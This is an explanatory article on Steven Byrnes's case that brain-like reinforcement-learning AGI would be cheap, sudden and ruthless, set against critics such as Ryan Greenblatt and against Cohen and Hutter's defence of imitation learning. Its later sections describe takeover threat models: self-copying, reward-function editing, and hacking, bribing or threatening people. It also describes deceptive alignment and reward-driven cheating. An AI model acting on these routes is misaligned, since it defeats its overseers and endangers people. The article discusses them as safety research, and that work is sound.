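# Brain-like reinforcement-learning AGI: why some language-model skeptics expect a more dangerous successor

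## The disagreement and the terms it uses

Large language models are programs that learn from enormous amounts of text to predict how a text continues. ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini all run on them. Artificial general intelligence, or AGI, means AI that can work out how to do whatever people can do, without human help. Researchers disagree about whether language models will ever become AGI. Language-model skeptics think they won't, however useful they get, and expect AGI to come from some other kind of machine, if it comes at all. Many skeptics find this reassuring, but it alarms Steven Byrnes, a skeptic who researches the safety of AI that works on the brain's principles. He expects AGI to learn from reward, as he thinks brains do, and to be ruthless unless someone finds a way to prevent it.

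His view puzzles people who don't separate the question of whether language models will become AGI from the question of whether the first AGI, whatever algorithm it uses, will be dangerous by default, meaning in the absence of safety techniques that nobody has yet invented. Byrnes (2023), in *AI doom from an LLM-plateau-ist perspective*, complained that critics of AI risk keep conflating the two. He cited the writer Venkatesh Rao, who argued at length that a model trained on internet text won't become a powerful agent, though an AI trained with a robot body might, and who treated this as enough to dismiss the worry. Byrnes replied that people will then build the AI with the robot body, so someone should ask whether that one is safe. He granted that skepticism about language models bears on timing, at least for the next year or two, but didn't see what it had to do with how AGI would behave.

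The answers combine in four ways. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, wrote *AI 2027*, a scenario that runs from language models to superintelligence within a few years; in one of its two endings, the AIs wipe out humanity. In *Foom & Doom 1* (2025), Byrnes counts the group among the researchers who focus on language models, though he too expects an abrupt change. He thinks a milder view is common among employees of Anthropic, which makes Claude. In what he admits is a caricature, *Why we should expect ruthless sociopath ASI* (2026) describes them as putting the chance of human extinction from AI between 5% and 50%. They would expect any ruthless AI to come from careless programmers, bad actors or a race between companies, rather than from the present path, so their "no" on default danger is heavily qualified. Yann LeCun, for years Meta's chief AI scientist, rejects language models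 as a route to AGI, as Byrnes does, but believes that a machine with the right built-in objectives would stay under control.

| | AGI will be dangerous by default | AGI will not be dangerous by default |
|---|---|---|
| **Language models will become AGI** | AI Futures Project | Many Anthropic employees, as Byrnes describes them |
| **Language models will not become AGI** | Steven Byrnes | Yann LeCun |

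The dispute followed here runs along the bottom row, between skeptics like Byrnes and skeptics like LeCun.

The disagreement over whether language models will become AGI is partly about what "AGI" means. In September 2026, after OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, Nvidia's chief executive Jensen Huang said that AGI had arrived, and OpenAI's president Greg Brockman said "I do think we're there." AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) points out that neither man offered a definition or a test. Byrnes sets a high bar for the term. His example in *Foom & Doom 1* is an AI that writes a business plan, founds the company and grows it to a billion dollars in annual revenue without any human intervention.

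### How developers make a language model

A language model is a network with billions of adjustable numbers, called weights, which start out random. In pretraining, the developer feeds it text from books and the internet, cut into tokens (words or pieces of words). At each point the network assigns a probability to every possible next token, and the training program adjusts the weights slightly to make the token that actually came next more probable. After trillions of such corrections, the network predicts human writing very well. To generate text, a program picks a token from the network's predictions, adds it to the text and runs the network again.

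That last step makes pretraining a case of imitative learning, in which the system gets its behaviour by predicting what people would say and outputting the prediction. Byrnes (2025), in *Foom & Doom 2*, calls this "the magical transmutation of observations into behavior" and thinks people have stopped noticing how strange it is. Someone who listens to a sentence predicts sounds, but to speak it she has to send commands to her mouth, and there is no simple way to translate the predicted sounds into those commands. On his account, people copy each other because they want to, while a pretrained network imitates without needing such a motive.

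A freshly pretrained model is as likely to continue a question as to answer it. Developers therefore train it further on human preferences, using reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People judge which of the model's outputs are better. A separate network learns to predict those judgments, and its scores serve as the reward for training the language model. A penalty that grows as the model's predictions move away from what they were after pretraining keeps the changes small.

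The next stage is reinforcement learning from verifiable rewards (RLVR), in which the model works on problems whose answers a computer can check, such as mathematics with a known solution or code that must pass tests. The model makes many attempts, and training raises the probability of whatever led to the successful ones. Humans don't need to provide examples of the particular approach it takes.

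Byrnes attributes about 99% of a language model's competence to imitation. He illustrates this with invented numbers for a hard proof. A random network might produce the proof with probability 10⁻⁵⁰, a pretrained one with probability 0.1%, the same model after RLHF with 1%, and after RLVR with 30%. Pretraining raises the probability by 47 factors of ten, and the later stages together add about two and a half. By this count, pretraining contributes 95% of the improvement, slightly less than Byrnes's own figure, though the result depends on a guessed starting probability. Counting in factors of ten also understates how much the later stages matter to a user, who would notice a large difference between a model that succeeds once in a thousand attempts and one that succeeds three times in ten. Byrnes allows that the balance could shift if RLVR keeps growing, and says people should then worry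 more about language models.

### Reward, world model, actor and critic

Reinforcement learning is training in which a system comes to favour whatever earned it reward. In RLHF and RLVR it adjusts a model that already produces sensible text. In brain-like AGI, Byrnes's term for future AI that uses the learning principles of the human brain, it would have to build competent behaviour from nothing. (He doesn't mean a copy of a brain, or a simulation of its spiking neurons, and the AI wouldn't necessarily have human drives.)

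A reward function is the rule that sets the score. In a chess program, the designers write a rule that gives one point for a win and minus one for a loss. According to *Foom & Doom 2*, the human reward function evolved, is located mainly in the hypothalamus and brainstem, and treats pain as bad and eating when hungry as good.

Byrnes expects brain-like AGI to be a kind of actor-critic, model-based learner. Its world model predicts what would follow from each thing it might do. Its critic then assigns each predicted situation a value, which estimates how much reward lies ahead from there, and its actor chooses the option with the best prospects. The learner needs a critic because reward usually comes late. A chess player, for example, gets no points for a strong position on move 12, so they have to judge where the position is heading.

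The critic can improve its estimates through temporal-difference learning, which compares its value for one moment with its value for the next:

error = reward + discount × value of next state − value of present state

The discount is a number between 0 and 1 that makes distant reward count for less than immediate reward. Suppose a cleaning robot moves from a corridor that its critic values at 6 to a room valued at 10, and collects no reward on the way. With a discount of 0.9, the error is 0 + 0.9 × 10 − 6 = 3, so the critic had underestimated the corridor's value. The program corrects only a fraction of the error at a time. With a step size of 0.1, it raises the corridor's value by 0.3, to 6.3. If the robot keeps making this move and the room stays at 10, the corridor's value approaches 9, where the error disappears. Repeated over many places, the procedure passes value backwards from a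 reward to the situations that lead to it, so a robot that earns reward only at its charging dock will come to favour the corridor three rooms away.

This arrangement matters for safety because the critic rates a plan before the machine carries it out, while the reward function responds only to what happens afterward. Training has pulled the critic towards the reward, so the two mostly agree in familiar situations, but they may disagree in new ones. The next update usually corrects the critic's mistake, but Byrnes points to plans where it would come too late, such as an AI's plan to copy itself onto outside computers or to edit its own reward function.

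### AlphaZero and MuZero

Two game-playing programs from DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, are the standard examples of this kind of learner. AlphaZero, from 2017, started with random weights and the rules of chess, shogi or Go. It played millions of games against itself and became stronger than the best earlier programs without using any human games. Its network produced a set of promising moves and an estimate of who would win, and the program used both to search through possible continuations. MuZero, from 2019, was not given the rules, so it learned a model of what its moves would lead to and used that model in its search. This let the same method handle Atari video games as well as board games.

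Byrnes says that the safety properties of brain-like AGI would be more like MuZero's than a language model's, though not exactly like either. He bases this on where each system's behaviour comes from. *New version of "Intro to Brain-Like-AGI Safety"*, his announcement of a revised series on the subject, gives the example of a MuZero whose reward function always returns zero, which would produce random moves forever. A language model without any reward is just a pretrained model, and it still writes like a person because it learned to do so from text. It has learned both courtesy and rudeness from people, and RLHF can favour the courtesy. A learner of MuZero's type has no such range of human behaviour to select from. Byrnes says that future programmers will find a slot in their source code for the reward function, and that nobody yet knows what to put there to make the machine care about people.

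MuZero is harmless. It plays games, and winning them is all anyone wanted from it. Byrnes is reasoning from the type of algorithm to a far more capable machine that no one has built, so the comparison can show where that machine's goals would come from but not, by itself, what they would be.

### Learning after release

Brains also keep learning for as long as they are in use. *What are the real problems of continual learning?* defines continual learning as a system's ability to keep improving throughout its existence. *Continual Learning Should Move Beyond Incremental Classification* (2025) describes the field as the study of how to accumulate knowledge in a changing environment. Byrnes uses the term more strictly in *You can't imitation learn how to continual learn* (2026), reserving "real" continual learning for lasting changes to the weights that build on earlier changes. A central example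 is AlphaZero's progress from random play to mastery.

Developers normally freeze a language model's weights at release, as Transformer's *Teaching AI to learn* explains, so praising a deployed model's answer doesn't change the network. A chatbot that remembers someone's name reads it from stored notes. One practical reason for the freeze is that training a network on new material tends to overwrite what it learned before, a problem called catastrophic forgetting. Developers can reduce this by mixing old material in with the new, or by attaching a small set of trainable weights to the frozen ones. There are experimental exceptions to the freeze, such as Google's Titans design, in which a small memory module updates its own weights during use while the main network stays fixed.

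The machine Byrnes has in mind would keep learning during ordinary work, so a safety test on Monday would cover a slightly different machine from the one running on Friday. The computer scientist Yejin Choi raised the same problem at Davos in early 2026, warning that earlier safety tests might no longer be valid for models that learn after release.

### How the position developed

Byrnes began writing about AI safety as a hobby around the time OpenAI released GPT-2 in 2019. In a couple of early posts, he asked what would happen if later GPT models became dangerous. In a comment under *AI doom from an LLM-plateau-ist perspective*, he recalls that he changed his mind after reading about the brain, where reinforcement learning was so central that he came to think no AI would become dangerously capable without it.

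He set out the whole case in 2022, in fifteen posts about as long as a 300-page book. His summary, *"Intro to Brain-Like-AGI Safety" series just finished*, already includes the actor-critic learner and the warning that researchers experimenting with such algorithms would probably create out-of-control AGI by accident, since no one had a good plan for avoiding it. He thought brain-like AGI might well arrive within a decade or two.

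Steven Byrnes says in *New version of "Intro to Brain-Like-AGI Safety"* that in early 2022 he hardly needed to defend the idea that an AI will exploit loopholes in its objective, because everyone in the field had watched it happen. After ChatGPT appeared at the end of that year, some readers believed that chatbots had solved the problem, so he added a section for them when he revised the series.

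Byrnes's 2023 post (he has since regretted the "plateau" in its title) separated the question of danger from the question of language models. He wrote there that he would be slightly less worried if he thought language models could reach AGI. In June 2025, *Foom & Doom 1* forecast a successor that would be cheap to build and arrive suddenly, and *Foom & Doom 2* explained why its makers would struggle to control it. In February 2026, he added in *Why we should expect ruthless sociopath ASI* that his conclusion would hold even if he was wrong about language models. He argued that anyone who did push them far beyond human knowledge would do so by making them choose actions for their results, which would bring back the danger.

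By the middle of 2026, Byrnes was trying to explain two camps to each other. One was Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who expect a rogue superintelligence unless someone makes a breakthrough, and the other was nearly everyone who works on language models. In *Sympathy for both sides of the egregious misalignment debate*, Byrnes (2026) found some truth in both positions. His own position has changed very little. *My AGI safety research* (Byrnes, 2026), a review he posted on 4 December, describes the main threat he works on as the same one he was blogging about in 2019.

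## Steven Byrnes's forecast of a cheap, fast successor to language models

In *Foom & Doom 1*, Byrnes defends most of a scenario called "foom". In this scenario, a small team in a basement builds a program that is unimpressive one month and far beyond any human the next, because it keeps rewriting itself to be smarter. People who worried about superintelligence often pictured this a decade or two ago, and Eliezer Yudkowsky was its best-known advocate. Most safety researchers now think it far-fetched, since language models have improved over years, in public, in data centres that cost billions. Byrnes still expects the small team, the cheap hardware and the short interval. He gives up only the self-rewriting, which he thinks the jump wouldn't need.

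Byrnes starts from the belief that language models will fall short, which he doesn't argue for in the post. He then works out what the next kind of AI would cost, how fast it would arrive and who could build it.

### The cortex as proof that a simple core exists

Byrnes believes that intelligence has a "simple(ish) core", a learning algorithm that nobody has discovered and that language models lack. Their developers compensate with huge amounts of computing and engineering. Forecasters who expect language models to reach superintelligence assume that more of both will be enough, but he finds the amounts required implausible.

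Byrnes's evidence is the human cortex, the folded outer layer of the brain, which handles vision, language, movement and reasoning. It consists of about 100 million repeating units, each with roughly six layers of neurons. Byrnes takes it to be more or less one learning algorithm repeated throughout, which starts from random connections and learns everything else from experience. Neuroscientists have dozens of conflicting theories about what the layers do, and their simulations are only toy models. If any theory were correct and complete, a programmer could turn it into software that does what people do. Nobody can, so Byrnes concludes that at least one powerful learning algorithm remains undiscovered.

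The genome provides evidence that doesn't depend on the cortex being so uniform. The instructions for building a brain have to fit in the genome, which isn't large, and little evolution happened between chimpanzees and people. The same human brain then invented farming, computers and rockets without any redesign, so evolution can't have supplied a separate mechanism for each.

Byrnes says that one AGI design could take up unfamiliar jobs without engineers or other AIs having to adapt it to each one. It could learn the way a person does at the controls of an unfamiliar remote-controlled robot, getting much better within hours without a research project. If a firm wanted AI to help with industrial design, by contrast, an economist would expect engineers to spend months adapting the AI to the work, and many people who expect language models to become AGI would expect other AIs to do the adapting.

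The brain is proof that such an algorithm is possible, but not that it is simple or that engineers lack it. One commenter under the post cited the researcher Beren Millidge, who has written that machine learning has already uncovered many of the cortex's secrets. The same commenter noted that several rivals to the transformer, the network design behind language models, match its performance without clearly beating it, and took this as a sign that scale matters more than design. Another commenter, who had modelled the basal ganglia (structures deep in the brain that help select actions), thought the cortex did roughly what a language model does. On that view, AGI would be a language model with some missing parts added.

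In the 2025 podcast interview *The Man Who Might SOLVE AI Alignment*, Liron Shapira suggested to Byrnes that human intelligence had evolved easily. Byrnes answered that some evidence points the other way, since vertebrates went 500 million years without producing a technological species.

### How much computing it would take

Byrnes guesses that about one gaming GPU, the graphics chip in a good home computer, would be enough both to train from scratch and to run an AGI as capable and as fast as a person. He also says that training would take a thousandth of the computing that went into language models in 2022. GPT-4, which OpenAI trained mostly in that year, took about 2 × 10²⁵ arithmetic operations, so a thousandth would be about 2 × 10²².

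Both guesses come from his views, defended in an earlier essay, about which computations the brain performs. In *Foom & Doom 1* he argues only that the cost of language models is a poor guide to the cost of their successor. Different learning algorithms need different amounts of computing to reach the same ability, as OpenAI found in 2020 when it compared transformers with an older type of network.

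A person needs two decades to grow up, but Byrnes expects training to take a couple of weeks, because chips are faster than neurons and many copies can learn side by side. He assumes at least a hundredfold speedup, and he thinks researchers will in practice use something like ten H100s, Nvidia chips common in data centres. An H100 performs about 10¹⁵ operations a second, so ten of them running without delays would finish the 2 × 10²² operations of training in 2 × 10⁶ seconds, or 23 days, which roughly matches his estimate. A gaming GPU a fifth as fast as one H100 would need about three years.

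Memory may be a tighter limit than speed. A commenter pointed out that the brain has around 100 trillion synapses, the connections between neurons. Storing one byte for each would take 100 terabytes, and a top gaming GPU holds 32 gigabytes. A system with a hundredth as many connections, at a quarter of a byte each, would still need 250 gigabytes. Ten H100s, the hardware Byrnes expects researchers to use, hold about 800 gigabytes, so they could fit this smaller system, but a home computer could not. The 100-terabyte system would fit on neither. Nobody knows how much of the information stored in synapses a program would have to copy.

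But his conclusions could still hold if his estimate is substantially wrong. Another commenter estimated that a human lifetime involves roughly 3 × 10²³ operations, fifteen times Byrnes's figure. That much computing cost about $200,000 in 2025, and the commenter expected the price to fall to around $30,000 within five years. Thousands of companies and universities could pay it.

### Why it would look useless until shortly before the end

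Byrnes thinks that once the new kind of AI is clearly relevant to AGI, turning it into superintelligence will take between 0 and 30 person-years of work. He reads *AI 2027* as estimating millions of person-years for the same step. His estimate covers only that step. Researchers have already spent decades on the earlier work, and he expects most of what remains to come before anyone is impressed.

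Byrnes calls a system "clearly relevant" if it does something visibly intelligent that language models can't already do, or if many people expect it to lead to AGI soon. Language models become impressive early because they can copy human abilities from text, but they then have trouble going much further because the text contains only what people already know. The kind of learner Byrnes expects has to work things out for itself, as people do. A person who hears a remark she doesn't understand says "huh?" and doesn't start repeating it on similar occasions. Deaf children in Nicaragua who grew up without a grammatical language made one up together, which Byrnes says a language model would never do if its training text contained no grammar.

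Such a learner would be worse than a cheap chatbot for most of its development, so it would attract few users and little money. Byrnes compares it to probabilistic programming, a branch of AI that does best on a few benchmarks and has some enthusiasts, but that most people ignore. By the time it could hold a conversation and do intellectual work that language models can't, it would have overcome every obstacle to superintelligence that he can think of. Its makers could then add neurons, run it faster, make it more curious and less interested in gossip, and let copies share what they had learned. His analogy is AlphaZero, which took a lot of work to reach the level of a skilled human and very little more to become superhuman.

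The change Byrnes forecasts is sudden partly because of when he starts counting. As language models improve, a new approach has to be more capable before it counts as relevant, which leaves less work to do after that point. The claim still matters, because governments and investors also react to what impresses them. But the 0 to 30 person-years measure how much warning people would get more than how hard the new system is to build.

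Byrnes considers a reply in the style of Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher who helped develop RLHF. In this reply, developers would use speed, scale and copying early to make up for a weak system's other defects, so the system would pass through the human range gradually. Byrnes answers that gradual progress needs a bottleneck that lets the system do impressive things but keeps it below superintelligence through hundreds of person-years of experiments, and he can't see what that would be. He adds that if the developers did get stuck, they could turn to some 100,000 neuroscience papers, which would become far more useful once someone understood the brain's method in outline. This is the weakest part of the case, because nobody has seen the algorithm, so Byrnes's inability to think of an obstacle is weak evidence that none exists.

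### Two years at most, without self-improvement

Byrnes expects the same stretch to take between zero and two years of calendar time. Zero would mean that a single training run took the system past both milestones, perhaps within a week.

The philosopher Nick Bostrom described the speed of such a climb in 2014 with a rough formula:

rate of change in intelligence = optimization power ÷ recalcitrance

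Optimization power is the effort that goes into making AI smarter, and recalcitrance is how strongly the problem resists that effort. *AI 2027* also forecasts that the world will change within months, but it treats recalcitrance as high and rising. Progress is still fast in its forecast because AIs take over the research and optimization power rises faster than recalcitrance. Byrnes expects recalcitrance to be low once someone has the right algorithm, so a few people working at an ordinary pace would be enough for fast progress. AIs might join in near the end and speed it up a little.

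Here he also disagrees with Yudkowsky, who has strongly emphasized how good AI will be at AI research. Byrnes thinks an AI would acquire that skill through a general competence that also works in every other field, and that the critical stage would be over by the time the AI could improve itself.

The resulting superintelligence wouldn't know everything. Byrnes imagines a million very fast copies of the mathematician John von Neumann that can share thoughts. They might know nothing about cryptocurrency when first asked, but after a day, which would feel to them like months or years of reading and trying out code, they would understand it better than any human expert.

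Byrnes doubts that anyone would be selling earlier versions. Training would cost so little that the developers wouldn't urgently need revenue, and engineers could accomplish more by improving the system than by preparing the current version for customers. Superintelligence might therefore escape from people still testing it, into a world with better chips and chatbots but otherwise much like today's. A cautious team with a long lead could slow down if it kept the algorithm secret, but Byrnes thinks this would give the team months of extra time at best.

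One commenter objected that even a brilliant AI would depend on human supply chains. Byrnes replied with a thought experiment in which everyone on Earth dies, leaving an AI of von Neumann's ability on one chip, with a solar panel and two remote-controlled robots. The robots scavenge more chips and panels, and each set runs another copy of the AI. The commenter had assumed the AI would stop when the power grid did, and agreed that with solar power it could rebuild industry, though slowly. They still disagreed about how fast an AI could take over while people ran the factories. The commenter thought the necessary technology would take at least a year of experiments. Byrnes thought an AI could take over much sooner by hacking computers and by hiring, bribing and threatening people.

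Byrnes said in June 2025 that superintelligence was probably 5 to 25 years away, but added that nobody knows. Language models went from nonexistent in 2018 to GPT-4 in 2023, and researchers wouldn't have to wait for giant data centres or a new generation of experts to build their successor. Still, given where researchers stood in 2025, he doubted they would reach superintelligence in under five years.

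### Whether someone would have found it already

Byrnes argues that a simple and hugely profitable algorithm could exist without anyone having found it yet. He concedes that such late discoveries are rare, but gives as examples wheels on suitcases, Bitcoin, the "torpedo" baseball bat of 2025 and, arguably, the nuclear chain reaction. He also cites causal inference, the study of how to tell causes from correlations, which confused researchers for decades until Judea Pearl and others supplied a simple framework.

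He also mentioned the Riemann hypothesis, a famous problem in number theory that carried a million-dollar prize and was still unsolved when he wrote. He said that people's long failure to prove it didn't show that the proof had to be complicated.

Others object that AI agents will find the new algorithm before people do. Byrnes predicted that language models would help with the discovery only as other research tools do, such as search engines and software libraries. That looks like an underestimate after the mathematical results AI systems produced in 2026. He also said he doesn't much care who makes the discovery, because he is worried about the world that follows it. But the answer matters to his forecast, because if thousands of AI agents do the searching, the companies with the biggest data centres are likely to find the algorithm before someone working in a basement does.

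### Ryan Greenblatt's case for a slower climb

The most detailed criticism under the post comes from Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at Redwood Research, an AI safety non-profit. He argues that people get a bad version of a technology before the good one, and that they can make up for a bad algorithm with more computing power. He expects that someone with a large cluster will train an inefficient version that automates big parts of AI research more than a year before anyone could train a superintelligence on a gaming GPU. His argument doesn't depend on language models reaching superintelligence.

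Greenblatt also describes a bottleneck that Byrnes couldn't see. An early system might need a thousand times more computing than a human brain does in a lifetime to match top experts, and Greenblatt thinks closing that gap would take substantial work. He isn't persuaded that a simple core would make development fast. He says a 30-page guide could explain most of what matters in a modern language model, but developing those ideas took many years.

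Byrnes accepts that the new AI will work badly before it works well, but he places that period before the starting point of his forecast, while language models are still better at everything the system can do.

Greenblatt's other main argument is that developers can mix imitation into any kind of AI. The brain may not learn by copying on the scale of a language model, but engineers could modify its algorithm and add 10²⁶ operations' worth of training on the best human data. They would want to do this to get results early, and capabilities would rise more smoothly. Byrnes imagines a module in Alice's brain that makes her automatically repeat remarks she has heard from Bob whenever she is in a similar situation. He thinks it would interfere with her understanding. He expects any system that includes imitation to be no better than a language model, and his claim only covers what happens after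 that. Greenblatt answered that people do learn from one another's behaviour, and that how the brain uses human data doesn't limit how engineers can use it.

Byrnes and Greenblatt both use Go as an analogy. Byrnes likens language models to the older Go programs, which played fairly well, and the new kind of AI to AlphaGo and its successors. Greenblatt pointed out that this comparison fits his own view better. It implies that language models would first automate a large share of human work. The new approach would then surpass the best people over a year or two, using vast computing resources rather than what would fit in a basement.

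The history of Go programs partly supports both sides. The first AlphaGo, which beat the champion Lee Sedol in 2016, began by imitating human games and then improved by playing itself, so a mixture of imitation and self-play did come first. AlphaGo Zero dropped the imitation a year later and was stronger. Between hours 15 and 40 of one training run, it went from about the thousandth-best player in the world to somewhat better than the best. Greenblatt cautions that a single run can make progress look misleadingly fast. Allowing for that, he estimates that going from a skilled player to a strongly superhuman one took 30 to 300 times more computing.

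He expects AI in general to need a larger increase in computing. He measures ability in standard deviations, the usual unit for how widely people spread around the average, and estimates that going from skilled to strongly superhuman takes a gain of 5.5. He thinks a tenfold increase in computing adds about 1.2 standard deviations when AI is close to the best humans. If that rate held throughout, the full gain would take nearly 40,000 times more computing.

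Greenblatt also thinks the brain looks far more complex than a language model, even counting only the parts that learn. Byrnes replies that people overstate the brain's complexity and that much of it is irrelevant to AGI, such as the circuitry that specifies which muscles to contract in order to vomit.

Another commenter argued that because natural selection works by small steps, each part of the brain's algorithm must have been useful by itself. If there were twenty such parts, engineers might find some of them, build an AGI that was very expensive or only as capable as an unskilled worker, and then spend years looking for the rest. A reader who sided with Byrnes replied that steam engines also developed step by step, but someone copying a finished one piece by piece may not have a working engine until the last piece is in place.

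Byrnes repeated that a system with parts missing wouldn't impress anyone. That seems doubtful for the commenter's examples, because an artificial unskilled worker that could learn any job would make headlines everywhere, even if it were expensive. Byrnes's forecast depends on the half-finished algorithm producing nothing like that, and the steam engine comparison shows only that this could happen.

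Greenblatt gave about a 3% chance that a small team with fewer than 32 H100s would go from an unimpressive system to superintelligence in under two weeks, before a larger group had built powerful AI. He said he might go a little higher out of deference to people who find it more likely. He gave about a 10% chance of some sudden advance worth at least two years of normal progress before AI can fully automate AI research, and thought that people in AI safety underrate this possibility. He expected the whole progression to take six months to a few years. This overlaps with the upper end of Byrnes's range, so they disagree less about speed than the 3% suggests. They disagree much more about how large the first dangerous system would be and how much warning people would have.

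Byrnes later studied where the efficiency gains in language models had come from, and in July 2026 he added a note to the post, standing by his estimate. He had concluded that the long run of improvements depends on features of language models that brain-like AGI wouldn't share, above all their need for large amounts of data and computing.

### What governments and safety researchers could do about it

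Many proposals for governing AI rely on the size of training runs, because only a few companies can afford the largest. The 2024 version of the European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses a systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations. Training the system Byrnes has in mind would take 1/500 of that number. He thinks that tens of thousands of actors around the world could train one once the method was known, and that full knowledge of every giant data centre would help a government only slightly.

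The research that leads up to it would be even harder to police, since it consists of people testing toy models and sharing papers and code online. Byrnes notes that the United States once restricted the export of an algorithm, but the algorithm spread anyway and the restrictions turned out to be unconstitutional. When a commenter concluded that AI governance was in a hopeless position, Byrnes called this mildly overstated but mostly his view. He sees some use in smaller measures, such as publicly assuring companies that they may cooperate on safety without breaking antitrust law.

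He also worries about campaigns against language models, because researchers who want to replace these models with something more powerful can agree with every complaint and present their own work as the remedy. Byrnes says almost everyone he can think of who does this research already describes it in safety terms like "controllability" and "robustness". He believes they are sincere and wrong. A volunteer for PauseAI, which campaigns to halt the development of more capable AI, replied that the group objects to growing capabilities whatever the algorithm. The volunteer hoped that rules for the biggest companies would prepare the public for stricter ones.

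In 2023 Byrnes thought that a pause on giant training runs could backfire, because researchers who couldn't enlarge language models would look for better algorithms instead. By August 2025 he felt mostly neutral about such a pause, and he told Shapira that this effect "rounds to zero". He would like to delay superintelligence because safety research is making progress but isn't ready, but he doesn't think a limit on large runs would delay it.

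Byrnes asks researchers who find a key part of the algorithm to keep it to themselves. He follows this rule too, and has declined in interviews to say how a better learner might work. He admits that secrecy has a drawback, because outsiders can't assess the risk or test their safety ideas on the actual algorithm unless the method gets out, and by then there will be no time to do anything with it.

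Shapira asked Byrnes for his "P(doom)", the probability that AI leads to catastrophe. Byrnes said "90% or something" and warned that he had more or less made the number up. The estimate covers AI over his lifetime, not language models in the next year, and it depends on his belief that the new kind of AI would arrive suddenly and be ruthless. He gave the same figure in February 2026.

Some researchers hope that AI will do much of the safety work. Byrnes has no objection to help from language models, but he doesn't expect much help from their successors. He thinks that once those systems could contribute to safety research at all, they would find it far easier to invent superintelligence. By then, superintelligence would need only a little more trial and error, while safety would still need new ideas about problems nobody had encountered. He wants people to develop safety techniques and methods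 for testing such systems in isolation while the new AI is still obscure, and perhaps before it is useful. Since he expects it to work on the brain's principles, they can start by studying brains, as he does.

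## The argument that learning from reward produces ruthless machines

Byrnes thinks the superintelligence he expects wouldn't care about people, and he argues for this separately from his forecast that it will arrive cheaply and suddenly. He makes the case in *Foom & Doom 2* and again in *Why we should expect ruthless sociopath ASI* (artificial superintelligence), which he wrote as a conversation with an imaginary optimist. A ruthless AI, in his sense, would lie, cheat and steal whenever that served its aims, and wouldn't care whether anyone, including its own programmers, lived or died.

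His argument has seven steps:

1. An AI that founds a company and runs it for years can't be acting at random, so something must explain how it finds actions that work.
2. In practice there are two explanations. Either the AI does what a skilled person would do, or it searches for actions that bring about outcomes it wants.
3. An AI that imitates people picks up their decency along with their skills. An AI that searches can learn everything about people without coming to care about them.
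4. An AI that searches gets its wants from its reward function and pursues them by any means that work, unless its designers prevent this.
5. Nobody knows how to prevent it.
6. Imitation will never produce superintelligence.
7. The first superintelligence will therefore be ruthless unless someone makes a breakthrough before then.

Byrnes calls AI that works by searching "consequentialist" because it chooses actions for the future they bring about. The optimist in his piece objects that ruthlessness is an oddly specific trait to expect from a random mind. Byrnes agrees that it is specific, but replies that programmers choose a type of algorithm rather than picking a mind at random, and he is asking what one particular type tends to produce.

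### Watching people without wanting what they want

Byrnes asks the reader to imagine an observer who sees a man called Ahmed in a queue. The observer learns that Ahmed wants something, and later that people who stand there get ice cream and nobody minds. Learning these facts doesn't make the observer want to join the queue, unless they already like ice cream and now know where to get it. Similarly, watching water run over a cliff doesn't make someone want to jump.

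Understanding Ahmed's feelings wouldn't change this. Hunters and soldiers think about what their targets want and believe, and use that knowledge to kill them. Most people would want to fit in with the queue, or would pity Ahmed if he looked sad, but Byrnes attributes these feelings to innate social drives, which a machine would have only if someone built them in.

In pretraining, the same adjustment that teaches a language model what a person wrote also makes the model more likely to write the same thing. People, by contrast, imitate only when something motivates them to. For example, someone may take up skateboarding because a person they admire does it, or avoid it because a person they despise does.

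Byrnes therefore thinks people are mostly right to trust a chatbot because it seems nice, but would be wrong to trust brain-like AGI on that basis. People who act kindly are rarely plotting something, so a network that learned kindness from human writing will usually also produce the behavior that normally follows it. An AI trained only by reward might also act kindly, since kindness is often useful to it. But if cooperation serves its interests in 95% of situations, Byrnes sees no reason to expect it to cooperate in the other 5%.

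Ahmed's queue shows that knowing about people doesn't by itself supply a motive. It doesn't show what motives a reward function could supply, so the argument for ruthlessness depends on what happens when programmers try to write a reward function.

### Why an imitator would probably be safe

Cohen and Hutter, in *Imitation Learning is Probably Existentially Safe*, defend Byrnes's more reassuring view of imitation learning. They point out that no human has ever gained total control over humanity, and that very few would let everyone die if they did. An AI that did both would be a terrible imitation of a person. Training pushes an imitator towards being indistinguishable from people, so they ask anyone who predicts that imitation learning will cause extinction to explain in detail how the training would fail.

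Cohen and Hutter reply to six such explanations. Yudkowsky, for example, argued that a system able to simulate human planning must contain a planner, which would discover that taking control is the best way to achieve its ends. They answer that a planner needs a goal and a list of available actions, and that it only produces a plan. Part of a network could work out which emails a person would send to get computers manufactured without sending them. They add that predicting people requires only human planning, which is a bit lazy and doesn't try to seize every available resource.

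Cohen and Hutter adapt another explanation, deceptive alignment, from a paper by Evan Hubinger and colleagues. A hidden agent inside the network would imitate people during training to protect itself from changes, then pursue its own goals after release. Cohen and Hutter reply that the network would also need a part that does the imitating. The agent's only useful job during training would be to approve that part's output, which takes no intelligence. They expect training to replace the agent with something simpler or more useful, though they don't call this argument conclusive.

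All this assumes that the imitation remains good in unfamiliar situations. Byrnes has some doubts, citing death threats made by an early version of Microsoft's Bing chatbot. He also notes that much of the training text is fiction. Cohen and Hutter consider a model that produces text as if it were writing a story about a superintelligence taking over. They argue that it would write what a human author could write, and that no human author knows how to take over the real world.

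Their defence applies only to imitation learning. They think some other kinds of AI are dangerous, and they single out reinforcement learners, which could understand what people want and still choose actions for the reward. Today's leading language models have been trained with both imitation and reinforcement learning.

### How much of a language model is imitation

One way to measure the contribution of each kind of training is to count bits, where every doubling of the chance of success is one bit. Applied to Byrnes's invented example of a difficult proof, this gives:

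| Stage of training | Chance of a correct proof afterwards | Increase | Bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (random network) | 10⁻⁵⁰ | | |
| Pretraining | 0.1% | 10⁴⁷ times | 156.1 |
| RLHF | 1% | 10 times | 3.3 |
| RLVR | 30% | 30 times | 4.9 |

Pretraining supplies about 156 of the 164 bits, the 95% found earlier, but the guessed starting chance is probably far too high. A network that chose each token at random from a vocabulary of 50,000 would write a particular 1,000-token proof with a probability of about 10⁻⁴⁷⁰⁰, and pretraining would then supply more than 99.9% of the bits. Byrnes's figure of 99% corresponds to a starting chance of about 10⁻²⁴⁸, and is a reasonable estimate of how much of the skill comes from pretraining.

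Counting bits is a poor way to tell where motives come from, because a few bits may be enough to change a motive. Suppose a pretrained model would cheat on a task once in a thousand attempts, and cheating earned the highest reward. RLHF and RLVR could raise that rate to 30% by adding eight bits, even though the model had learned to cheat from human text.

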